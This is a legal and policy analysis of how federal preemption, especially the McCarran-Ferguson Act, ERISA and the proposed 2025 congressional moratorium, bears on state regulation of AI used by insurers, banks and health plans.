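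Even without such a statute, the states' position is uncertain. New York requires banks to pay interest on the escrow accounts that hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024; syllabus on FindLaw), the Supreme Court confirmed that Dodd-Frank does not let federal law take over the whole field, and it told the Second Circuit to compare New York's rule with those in the Supreme Court's earlier bank cases. In 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for the bank anyway. The First and Ninth Circuits have upheld similar laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). Judge Pérez, dissenting, pointed out that the federal Truth in Lending Act requires banks to pay the interest that state law prescribes on some of these accounts.

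The OCC has meanwhile sided with the banks. Two rules, in force since June 18, leave the payment of escrow interest to a bank's business judgment and declare state laws on the subject preempted (Consumer Finance Monitor, *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws*, 2026). Ten states sued the OCC in August (Finkelstein, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*, 2026). The Supreme Court has asked the administration whether it should hear the escrow-interest dispute (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

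A state rule on the models that banks use to approve loans could meet the same objection. Dodd-Frank would give the state some procedural help, because the Comptroller must decide such questions case by case, on substantial evidence, and review each decision every five years. But those safeguards cover only laws that "directly and specifically" regulate a consumer's financial transaction or account. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 covers lending along with six other subjects, so a court might find that the safeguards do not apply to it.

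The two main federal privacy statutes set minimum standards that states may exceed. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to explain how they share customers' data, lets states give customers more protection, and leaves state insurance regulators to enforce its privacy provisions against insurers. The federal health privacy rules, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), also leave stricter state laws in force.

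Even when one federal statute lets states adopt stricter rules, another can preempt them. In 2003, California passed a law that gave bank customers more control over data sharing than Gramm-Leach-Bliley required. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act partly preempted it. A general federal ban on state AI laws could also preempt a state rule against training models on patients' records, even if HIPAA permits the rule as a stricter protection.

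HIPAA also covers less of the AI industry than its reputation suggests. It applies to health plans, care providers and clearinghouses. Since Congress amended the law in 2009, contractors that handle records for a health plan, including technology companies, have also had direct duties. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, is therefore slightly too broad in stating that HIPAA does not apply to technology companies. A company whose chatbot reads records that patients upload themselves usually has no HIPAA duties, so state law matters more there.

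States have long controlled medical practice, but federal statutes do little to protect that control. States license and discipline physicians, and the federal drug and device statute expressly leaves alone a doctor's authority to prescribe a lawfully marketed device. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court stopped the attorney general from using federal drug law against doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide statute, because it found no sign that Congress meant to regulate medical practice generally. The Court inferred Congress's intent from its silence, and courts would have much less to infer if an AI statute expressly barred state laws on medical AI.

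Federal rules for medical devices are close to a ceiling, because Congress barred states from adding safety requirements that differ from them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rule barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that design after a full review. The Court had allowed similar claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only as equivalent to an older product. Most medical AI reaches the market through clearance, so states still have some room to regulate it.

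Electricity and telephone law limit a federal agency's powers. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale electricity sales and leaves retail sales to the states. The Act would not stop Congress from passing a separate statute that blocks a state's rule on the algorithms its utilities use to decide which customers to disconnect.

The telephone provision, section 152(b) of Title 47, is the closest match to section 1012(b). It provides that nothing in the Communications Act "shall be construed to apply" to intrastate service or to give the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) power over it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court treated this as a rule of construction as well as a limit on the agency, and refused to let the FCC dictate how state regulators depreciated phone companies' equipment when they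 set local rates. The rule also covers later amendments to the Act. When Congress ended state control of mobile carriers' prices in 1993, it did so "notwithstanding" section 152(b). But the rule would not apply to a federal AI law outside the Communications Act.

| Sector and provision | Who regulates | Floor or ceiling | Does a clear-statement rule bind later statutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, 15 U.S.C. 1012(b) | States | Neither; state law prevails over general federal statutes that would impair it | Yes, unless the statute specifically relates to insurance |
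| Insured employer health plans, 29 U.S.C. 1144(b)(2)(A) | States regulate the insurer, the Labor Department the plan | Mostly a floor | Not in ERISA, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act covers state insurance laws |
| Self-funded employer health plans, 29 U.S.C. 1144(b)(2)(B) | Labor Department | Ceiling | No |
| Medicare Advantage, 42 U.S.C. 1395w-26(b)(3) | Federal Medicare agency; states handle licensing and solvency | Ceiling, apart from licensing and solvency | No |
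| National banks, 12 U.S.C. 25b | OCC, with state consumer laws | States may be stricter up to the point of significant interference | No; other federal statutes may preempt |
| Financial privacy, 15 U.S.C. 6807 | Federal agencies and states | Floor | No |
| Health privacy, HIPAA | Federal health department and states | Floor | No |
| Medical practice | State licensing boards | Neither | No |
| Medical devices, 21 U.S.C. 360k | FDA | Ceiling where a specific federal requirement applies | No |
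| Retail electricity, 16 U.S.C. 824 | State commissions | Neither; the type of sale decides | No |
| Intrastate telephone service, 47 U.S.C. 152(b) | State commissions | Neither; the type of service decides | Only amendments to the Communications Act |

No other sector here has a rule as broad as insurance's. Congress could override most of these provisions with a general ban that did not mention the industry, and the provisions on devices and self-funded plans already favor federal law. State officials in those sectors would have only the ordinary presumption against preemption.

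The insurance rule also has limits. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a criminal sentencing case, the Supreme Court said that a later Congress may depart from an earlier interpretive statute either expressly or by implication. An AI developer could argue from *Dorsey* that a broad ban on state AI laws implicitly covered insurance. Most courts would probably still require the specific reference that section 1012(b) calls for.

 

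### Health coverage under several regulators

In health coverage, several authorities already govern different uses of the same technology. In an NAIC survey that KFF cites, 84 percent of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning, for tasks that included prior authorization, the decision on whether to cover care before a patient receives it. An insurer may use the same software to review claims on policies it sells, claims it processes for self-funded employers, and claims from retirees in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. A state rule on AI claim review applies to the policies the insurer sells but generally not to the other two groups.

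ERISA's deemer clause is the obstacle to state regulation of self-funded plans. KFF concludes that ERISA would likely preempt state AI laws on claim review for these plans, and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that only the federal government can regulate them. Some legislators write this limit into their bills. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a trade summary of seven state laws passed in 2026, notes that the Illinois law excludes self-insured ERISA plans.

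This exclusion covers most people with job-based insurance. In KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), a survey of 1,937 employers, 71 percent of covered workers were in self-funded plans, up from 67 percent in KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025). The share was 25 percent at firms with 10 to 199 workers and 85 percent at larger firms. State rules are therefore much more likely to protect workers at small firms than at large ones.

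The 71 percent is only an approximate measure of who falls outside state law. The survey inflates the figure by including state and local governments, whose plans ERISA does not govern. But the figure must also leave out some level-funded plans, in which the employer takes on a little risk and buys stop-loss insurance for the rest. At smaller firms, 38 percent of covered workers had these plans, while KFF counts only 25 percent as self-funded. Level-funded plans also escape rules that bind insured plans. *ERISA 101*, a fact sheet from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, counts people rather than workers, and only those in ERISA plans. It reports 78.4 million in self-insured plans and 57.5 million in insured ones, so about 58 percent are self-insured.

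Self-funded plans still have federal duties. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF reports that no guidance explains what this means when software does the reviewing. Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor vendors, though workers have not yet won a health plan case on that basis. The Labor Department sued one large claims administrator for denying claims automatically and in bulk without checking medical necessity, and the company settled and paid into a fund for patients. The department could use the same legal theory against an administrator whose software denied claims this way, but only after the denials had occurred.

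Under the U.S. Code, federal Medicare Advantage standards override all state laws on the plans except those on licensing and solvency. Another section requires an insurer to hold a state license as a risk-bearing company before offering a plan. A state insurance commissioner might try to make sound AI governance a condition of that license, but a court would probably see the condition as a rule about how the plan decides claims and reject it.

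Federal officials have also enforced the boundary against several states that tried to stop insurers from cutting brokers' commissions on Medicare Advantage plans. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sent state insurance departments a memo, obtained by Becker's (*CMS*), reminding them that federal law preempts such rules. UnitedHealthcare was already suing Idaho's insurance director over the same issue. The McCarran-Ferguson Act doesn't protect the states' rules because the Medicare Advantage statute regulates health plans that insurers sell and so specifically relates to insurance. ERISA's deemer clause also meets this test because it mentions the business of insurance.

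Federal rules from 2023 protect retirees in Medicare Advantage against automated denials. A plan may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Regulators proposed further rules on bias in 2024 but did not finalize them. In Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, federal rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make denials but do not mention AI. States can add requirements through their contracts with private plans.

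States also control the health plans they buy for their own employees, which ERISA does not cover. In September 2026, Connecticut's comptroller announced AI rules for the state's employee plans and asked legislators to extend similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Even that extension would leave out private employers' self-funded plans.

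Fragmentation can cause conflict, duplication and gaps, and conflict seems the least serious of the three here. RISE found that the seven state laws all keep a human in charge of denials, and the Medicare Advantage rules do as well, so one careful review process could satisfy most of them. Duplication is more likely, since each authority has its own disclosure forms, audits and reporting dates. The clearest gap is in self-funded plans, where workers have general rights but no rule specifically requires anyone to test the software or tell patients about it.

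One proposal would close the gap by regulating the software. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan 2026) reviews an article in which law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes that states validate claim-review algorithms before vendors sell them and monitor them afterward, much as the FDA treats high-risk devices. Specialized state offices would run the system, and patients could sue. Because the duties would fall on vendors, the same standard would apply to every kind of plan that bought the product. ERISA generally leaves in place laws that do not single out benefit plans, and Monahan thinks product regulation could arguably qualify. Oliva concedes that courts might disagree, in which case self-funded plans would remain outside the rules.

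The proposal has two weaknesses that Monahan does not discuss. First, Oliva expects it to reach Medicare Advantage plans even if the ERISA argument fails, but the Medicare preemption clause has no exception for product rules, so vendors would have a strong preemption argument there too. Second, the proposal could be easier for a federal AI statute to displace. Because it would regulate algorithms by name, a savings clause for generally applicable law would not cover it. Features such as the focus on vendors and the separate enforcement office, which distance it from insurance regulation for ERISA purposes, would also make it harder to defend as a law regulating the business of insurance. A state could still argue under *Fabe* that the software decides whether insurers pay their policyholders, but the argument would be simpler for a rule aimed at insurers.

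### How Congress has narrowed the insurance reservation

Congress has also deliberately legislated on insurance in cases other than ERISA and Medicare Advantage. In 1986 it let businesses form risk retention groups, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, and exempted these groups from most regulation outside their home state. The NAIC notes that both Gramm-Leach-Bliley and Dodd-Frank reaffirmed the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Both laws also made exceptions to state control. Gramm-Leach-Bliley bars states from significantly interfering with banks' insurance sales, and Dodd-Frank lets only a customer's home state tax and regulate certain specialized policies that insurers sell without a local license.

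Congress needed only one new subsection of the McCarran-Ferguson Act to repeal health insurers' antitrust exemption. U.S. Congress' *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020* (2021) provides that nothing in McCarran-Ferguson shall modify, impair or supersede the antitrust laws with respect to health insurance. Because this wording covers the whole of McCarran-Ferguson, a state can no longer use even the anti-preemption clause to shield health insurers from federal antitrust law. The clause still protects state health insurance rules from other general federal statutes, including a future AI ban.

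It is less clear whether the repeal was needed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Welcomes Passage of The Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act* (2021) said it would end distracting arguments over when the exemption applied. It also reported that the department had already enforced antitrust law against health insurers in transactions worth more than $160 billion over five years, which gives some support to the NAIC's view that the change was redundant. But the exemption mattered more for agreements among competing insurers than for transactions.

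Congress also kept the repeal narrow. It defined health insurance to include dental coverage and exclude life, property and casualty insurance, so Colorado's car insurers kept an exemption that its health insurers lost. An AI bill could divide the industry the same way, barring state rules on claim-review software but not those on car insurance pricing, or the reverse.

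## 2019 to 2026: states write AI rules for insurers and exempt them from general AI laws

State insurance regulators have mostly governed AI by explaining how older statutes apply to it. Only a few states have passed insurance laws that name algorithms or AI. The distinction would matter under a federal ban on state AI laws if the ban exempted generally applicable law. In practice, insurers may notice little difference, since an examiner can ask about the same pricing model under either kind of rule.

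### Guidance that restates existing law

In June 2017 New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, asked every life insurer in the state what outside data it used to assess applicants, who supplied the data and how its algorithms weighed it. Insurers had begun to judge applicants on information such as credit scores and purchasing habits, sometimes in place of a medical exam. In January 2019 the department followed up with a circular letter, a notice explaining how a regulator interprets the law. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's client memo *New York Department of Financial Services Addresses Use of External Consumer Data* (2019), the department's two main concerns were that outside data could disguise underwriting by race and that applicants often could not learn why an insurer had turned them down.

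Under the 2019 letter, a life insurer should not use an outside data source until it has checked for itself, without relying on the vendor's assurance, that the source does not use race or another prohibited trait. The insurer also needs both actuarial support and a valid explanation for treating similar applicants differently, so a correlation alone is not enough. It must give a rejected applicant the specific reasons and the source of the information, even if the vendor considers its algorithm a trade secret. The department based the letter on sections of the New York Insurance Law that already banned the use of race in underwriting and entitled applicants to reasons.

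A second circular letter, in July 2024, covered nearly all insurers in the state but only their underwriting and pricing, not claims. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) explain its test in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*. The insurer first checks whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group among otherwise similar customers. If it doesn't, the insurer can stop. If it does, the insurer must change the model and start again unless there is a legitimate and lawful reason. Even with such a reason, the insurer must search for another method that would meet its business needs with less effect on the group. If it finds one, it should switch and test the new version. Otherwise it may keep the model but must repeat the search at least once a year.

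The department says insurers should run this test before they put a model into use. They don't have to collect customers' race for it, because they test only for traits they already know or can reasonably estimate. The letter mentions, but does not endorse, one method that estimates race from surname and address. The department set no statistical threshold, so each insurer decides how large a difference counts as disproportionate.

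The search for a less discriminatory method makes it harder to argue that the letter only restates existing law. The search resembles the test that federal courts use for disparate impact in housing and employment, and an insurer could argue that New York's legislature never wrote that test into the insurance code. The department could answer that a company that ignores a fairer and equally useful method is discriminating unfairly in the ordinary sense of the statute. Either way, the department would have to prove a breach of the statute to punish anyone, because a circular letter cannot create an offense.

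The NAIC followed a similar process nationally. In August 2020 it adopted nonbinding principles that insurers' AI should be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent, and secure and robust. The NAIC (2023) then turned them into a model bulletin, which a commissioner can issue to insurers without new legislation. The bulletin applies existing model acts to AI. Most states adopted these acts long ago, and they cover unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and market examinations.

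Under the bulletin, regulators also expect each insurer to have a written AI program, run by senior managers who answer to the board, that covers every stage from product design to fraud detection. The controls should be stricter where a wrong decision would do more harm and where people are less involved in making it. Insurers should disclose their use of AI to consumers. They should check vendors' systems against the standards that apply to insurers and, "where appropriate and available," obtain contract terms that allow audits and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin only encourages testing for bias, whereas New York expects it.

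The bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer and also violates existing insurance standards, so it creates no new violation. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, reminded colleagues before the vote that it was "an interpretive bulletin," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. An insurer does not break the law merely by lacking a written program, though it would have a hard time in an examination.

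The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects laws that a state has enacted, so a bulletin that only interprets statutes may not qualify. The states would lose little if Congress or a court overrode the bulletin, because the statutes behind it do qualify and a commissioner could still enforce them. Examiners would no longer have the bulletin's standard list of questions about models, but they could ask many of the same questions under their general powers.

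### Laws that single out algorithms and AI

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) created the statute on which Regulation 10-1-1 is based. It defines unfair discrimination partly by results. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data or a model that correlates with race or another protected trait, the use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. Suppose a score raises one group's car premiums by 15 percent on average, while the group's claims cost 10 percent more. The insurer could probably defend most of the increase but might have to remove the rest.

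Colorado adopted the rule that the Texas Supreme Court did not find in the Texas Insurance Code in Patrick Ojo's case. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a Colorado homeowner with Ojo's complaint would have a better chance of suing under the Fair Housing Act than Ojo had, because the federal claim would support the state's policy to the extent that the two standards match.

The legislature left the difficult task of measuring discrimination to the commissioner. The Division of Insurance divided the work into a governance regulation and a testing regulation. The governance rule took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and an amended version has covered car and health insurers since October 2025. The division proposed a testing rule for life insurers in September 2023 but had not finished it by July 2024, when Alvarez and colleagues wrote that the division was still grappling with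 which statistical measures to prescribe.

The amended governance rule contains no test either. The Colorado Division of Insurance requires insurers to describe the testing they have done "pursuant to requirements established by the Division." For a type of insurance with no such requirements, a company could complete all its paperwork without measuring whether its models treat groups differently. The statute protects nine traits, including religion, sex and disability, but the framework that the rule requires insurers to build to detect unfair discrimination covers only race.

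The regulation also covers only models that use "external consumer data," such as credit scores, shopping habits or driving data from a car. For health insurers, this excludes medical records. If an insurer uses a covered model to help deny or modify a request for care, a health care provider must be ultimately responsible for the decision. But if claim-review software uses only a patient's medical records, the regulation does not apply, and the patient must rely on other health insurance law.

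The statute also makes insurers' submissions secret. Customers cannot obtain them through open-records requests or subpoenas, or use them as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner may use them in enforcement and may publish data that does not identify companies. Secrecy probably encourages insurers to report problems, but customers must rely on the commissioner to act on those problems.

*California SB 1120* (2024) targets one decision, whether care is medically necessary. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software that assists with the review must consider the individual patient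 and may not rely solely on group data, and regulators may inspect it.

The law does not stop software from approving care, and it sets no minimum time for a human reviewer to spend on a denial. A clinician who accepted the software's recommendation after only glancing at the case would violate the duty to consider the patient's history, but a regulator would have to prove that the review was that brief.

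SB 1120 added the same duties to two codes because California divides regulation of health coverage between a department for managed care plans and the insurance commissioner. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) links the commissioner's half to federal law. SB 1120 requires insurers to apply these tools consistently with federal health department rules, and 2024 federal rules require most health insurers that receive federal money to look for and reduce discrimination by such tools. If federal officials repealed those rules, part of the California standard would change.

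SB 1120 closely follows an older California rule that bars any individual other than a qualified clinician from denying care as medically unnecessary. If a federal ban removed SB 1120's provisions on software, the state could argue that a denial no clinician had made still broke the older rule. An insurer could reply that the older rule restricts only people, and a program is not a person. The AI provisions settle that argument in the patient's favor, so a ban would reopen it even with the older rule still in force.

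### How uniform the rules are

The NAIC (2026) counted 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted its bulletin by May 1, 2026. Other counts published in 2026 range from 23 to 25, probably because they use different dates or treat the District differently. Twenty states and the District adopted it in 2024, four states in 2025, and none in the first four months of 2026. The early speed is impressive for American insurance regulation, but adoption seems to have nearly stopped at about half the states.

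The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have guidance or rules of their own. In addition to SB 1120, California has a 2022 bulletin on racial bias in insurance, and Texas relies on a bulletin from 2020. Another 22 states, including Florida, Ohio and Georgia, are neither on that list nor on the list of states that have adopted the NAIC's bulletin. None of the four most populous states (California, Texas, Florida and New York) has adopted it.

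In December 2025 the NAIC (2025) told congressional leaders that over half of all states had adopted "this or similar guidance," which is correct only if the count includes states that issued their own guidance instead of adopting the bulletin. Two of the four commissioners who signed the letter, from North Dakota and Utah, come from states that had not adopted the bulletin. Sonnichsen and colleagues describe state supervision of AI as "highly coordinated and consistent." This fairly describes the adopting states, which share most of a text, although *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that an NAIC representative has acknowledged that some states adopted it only in part.

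Counting the bulletin's adopters is a crude way to measure uniformity. An Ohio insurer must avoid unfairly discriminatory rates with or without a bulletin, because the duty comes from the rating law. States differ more in the proof they require. New York expects a test before an insurer uses a model, Colorado plans to prescribe the test, and the bulletin leaves testing to the insurer. A national insurer could probably meet all three standards by running New York's test everywhere and adding whatever Colorado requires, so the differences add cost more than they create conflict.

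A binding model law could reduce these differences, but only if legislatures passed it with similar wording. In the fall of 2025, regulators were divided over whether to write one, according to *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025). Meanwhile, several states have begun to test a common examination tool for AI.

### What insurers report about their use of AI

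Between 2021 and 2025, groups of states working through the NAIC surveyed insurers in four lines of business. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the results.

| Line of business | Survey year | States | Insurers responding | Share using, planning or exploring AI | Most common uses among those compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 88% | Claims (80%), fraud detection (58%) |
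| Home | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 70% | Underwriting (62%), claims (60%) |
| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 58% | Marketing, underwriting |
| Health | 2025 | 16 | 93 | 84% | Fraud detection (65%), pricing and plan design (63%) |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. The car insurance survey predates ChatGPT, so its figure probably understates current use. The surveys also reached mainly large companies, such as car insurers with more than $75 million in premiums. For life and health insurers, the states counted generalized linear models as machine learning. Insurers have used this standard statistical method for decades, so a company could count as an AI user without adopting anything new. Life insurers nonetheless reported the lowest share.

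Cole and colleagues report that 128 life insurers were using, planning or exploring AI in marketing, but only 94 reported doing so for any purpose, so either the 128 counts something other than companies or one of the numbers is wrong. The health figure is also uncertain. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, gave early results in which 92 percent of health insurers used, planned or explored AI and 83 percent were actively using it. The final 84 percent may therefore describe only current use, and the broader share may be higher.

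In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 68 percent of companies selling individual major medical policies used or explored AI to approve prior authorizations, while 12 percent reported using it to deny them. This suggests that most insurers, by their own account, already kept AI out of denials, the decision that California regulates. Fourteen percent used AI to infer sensitive information such as race. They could have been discriminating or trying to detect discrimination, since an insurer that does not know its customers' race has to estimate it to run a test like New York's. More than half of the companies used components from outside vendors, and 15 percent relied on them entirely.

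Insurers' self-reports cannot show whether their use of AI harms customers. The states agreed not to use the health survey to judge companies' compliance with the law, which probably made the answers franker but meant that a troubling answer had no direct consequence. The questions covered what companies do with AI and how they govern it, not how often the software was wrong. The NAIC's announcement that nearly 92 percent of health insurers had governance principles modeled on its own concerned only whether the principles existed. The survey also left out self-funded employer plans and Medicare Advantage.

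Lawsuits offer a different but equally partial kind of evidence. Cole and colleagues describe a case in which Black homeowners alleged that State Farm's automated tools for processing claims and detecting fraud produced racial disparities. The homeowners compared their treatment with that of a white neighbor who had similar roof damage. A survey of insurers would be unlikely to reveal such a difference, because a company doesn't see a homeowner's experience of a claim the way it sees the claim itself, and few companies would volunteer the result.

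California's insurance department is now running its own survey, which asks insurers how they use and govern AI and what part vendors play. Answers are due on December 30, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the answers and a public workshop on December 15 to decide whether it needs new safeguards.

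### Exempting the firm or exempting the activity

When legislators write AI rules for all businesses, insurers usually ask for an exemption because they already have a regulator. A legislature can exempt the whole company or only its insurance work. An insurer that uses AI for something any business does, such as hiring, is exempt from the general law under the first approach but not the second.

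Colorado has tried both. Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. Deployers also had to manage the risks, assess each system's impact every year, notify people of its use and offer a way to appeal a bad result. The insurance clause treated an insurer as fully compliant with the entire act if it was subject to the 2021 insurance statute and the commissioner's rules. Those rules concern insurance practices such as pricing and claims, so an insurer that screened job applicants with AI would have satisfied the act by following rules that didn't cover hiring. The applicants would have had to rely on older employment law.

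The clause was even less clear for vendors. It also treated the developer of an AI system used by an insurer as compliant if the insurance statute applied, but that statute binds insurers and does not directly regulate their vendors. A strict reading would exclude every outside vendor, while a loose one could let a vendor with a single insurance customer claim to have satisfied the act for every product it sold.

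The act set different terms for other industries. A bank counted as compliant only if its regulators examined it under AI guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required audits for discrimination. Health care providers were exempt only when AI made recommendations that a provider had to act on before they took effect. The bank clause was the most demanding of the three because, unlike the insurance clause, it required the substitute rules to be at least as strict as the act.

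Colorado replaced Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2026, before it took effect and while a lawsuit was challenging it. The new act, Senate Bill 26-189, relies mainly on notices to consumers and documentation from developers. It exempts insurers only for their insurance practice, which closes the most obvious gap in the earlier law.

A smaller gap remains within insurance. The 2021 statute applies to home insurers, so they appear to qualify for the new act's exemption. But Regulation 10-1-1 covers only life, car and health insurance. A home insurer in Colorado may therefore avoid the general act's notice duties without having to keep the model inventory or file the signed reports required of car insurers. The general ban on unfair discrimination still applies to home insurers, and the commissioner may investigate their models at any time. The commissioner could close the gap without new legislation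 by writing a rule for home insurance.

The 2021 statute does not apply to title insurers, so the exemption does not either. If a title insurer used AI in consumer decisions that the new act covers, it would answer to the attorney general, while most other insurers would answer to the commissioner.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The ban exempts insurers, and developers of the systems they use, when they are providing insurance services and are subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. It still covers an insurer's hiring software, and the rest of the act, such as the ban on systems designed to encourage self-harm, still applies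 to insurers. Banks received a broader exemption from the discrimination ban, because a federally insured bank counts as complying if it obeys federal and state banking laws, whatever it uses the system for.

The Texas exemption probably deprives insurance customers of little protection. After *Ojo*, the Texas Insurance Code allows credit scores that have an unintended disparate impact, and TRAIGA would allow them too if it fully covered insurers, because Texas chose to require intent in both laws. The exemption matters more for enforcement, since it leaves intentional discrimination in insurance to the insurance regulator instead of the attorney general.

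Virginia nearly enacted a broad exemption for insurance companies. House Bill 2094, which the legislature passed in early 2025, would have imposed duties on developers and deployers much like those in Colorado's first act. The bill exempted insurers that the State Corporation Commission, the state's insurance regulator, supervised and examined for unfair discrimination. It also exempted systems that others built for those insurers' insurance business. Because the exemption covered the companies themselves, it would apparently have extended to their hiring tools.

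Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. This reversed the usual effect of such an exemption, leaving insurers with more AI guidance than the industries the bill would have covered. Virginia had adopted the NAIC bulletin in July 2024, so its insurers were already expected to keep a written AI program. The bill would have given lenders, landlords and employers comparable duties, but after the veto they had none under a general AI statute.

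By keeping insurers under their own statute, Colorado also gave its rules for them the best chance of surviving a federal ban. The commissioner could invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act to defend Regulation 10-1-1. The attorney general would have a much harder time defending Senate Bill 26-189 on the same ground, even for a title insurer, because its purpose is to regulate automated decisions of many kinds. A court might uphold the bill's insurance provisions separately, as the Supreme Court did with parts of Ohio's statute in *Fabe*, but the Act would not protect its rules on lending, housing and hiring.

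## 2025: Congress considers a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July, and an attempt to revive it that autumn failed, so no court had to decide whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act would have protected state insurance rules. Insurance regulators told Congress that the Act would have protected them. The House text is detailed enough to check that claim rule by rule.

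### The House text

The ban was section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the wording, which would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

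The last of these terms, "automated decision system," mattered most for insurers. It covered any computational process derived from AI, statistical modeling, or data analytics that issues a simplified output, such as a score, and materially influences or replaces a human decision. A car insurer's credit-based score fits that definition even if the insurer calculates it with a method from the 1980s. The NAIC complained that the language could reach calculations in millions of Excel spreadsheets. That was probably an exaggeration, since a spreadsheet that only adds up premiums does not score anyone, but most models that insurers use to set rates would have counted.

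The bill let states keep a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so that people adopt AI more easily.
- It imposes no substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on other systems with comparable functions.
- Any fee it charges is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems that do not use AI.

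A separate exception covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The bill joined the three conditions with "and." Read literally, it required a law to meet all of them to survive, so even an old consumer protection statute would fail because its purpose was not to help AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), who defend the proposal in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, treat the conditions as separate exceptions and conclude that general laws would survive. Their reading probably matches what the sponsors wanted, but the text supports it poorly. The bill did not define "regulate," so a state could still have argued that its old statute did not regulate AI.

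### How the Senate removed the ban

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore linked the ban to federal money. His committee's first version, on June 5, offered $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI rules, as Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported. That version also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

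After a June 25 revision, Cruz called the program optional in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* and said it would leave a state's "tech-neutral laws" alone. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that if a state took some of the new money and then broke the pause, even by mistake, the Commerce Department could have withdrawn the state's earlier broadband grants, from a pool of $42.45 billion, as well as the new money. They thought private companies could probably sue too, because courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, warned that even states that refused the new money could face pressure, since every state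 would have had to certify compliance in its broadband reports.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the ban, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed within days. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The president signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

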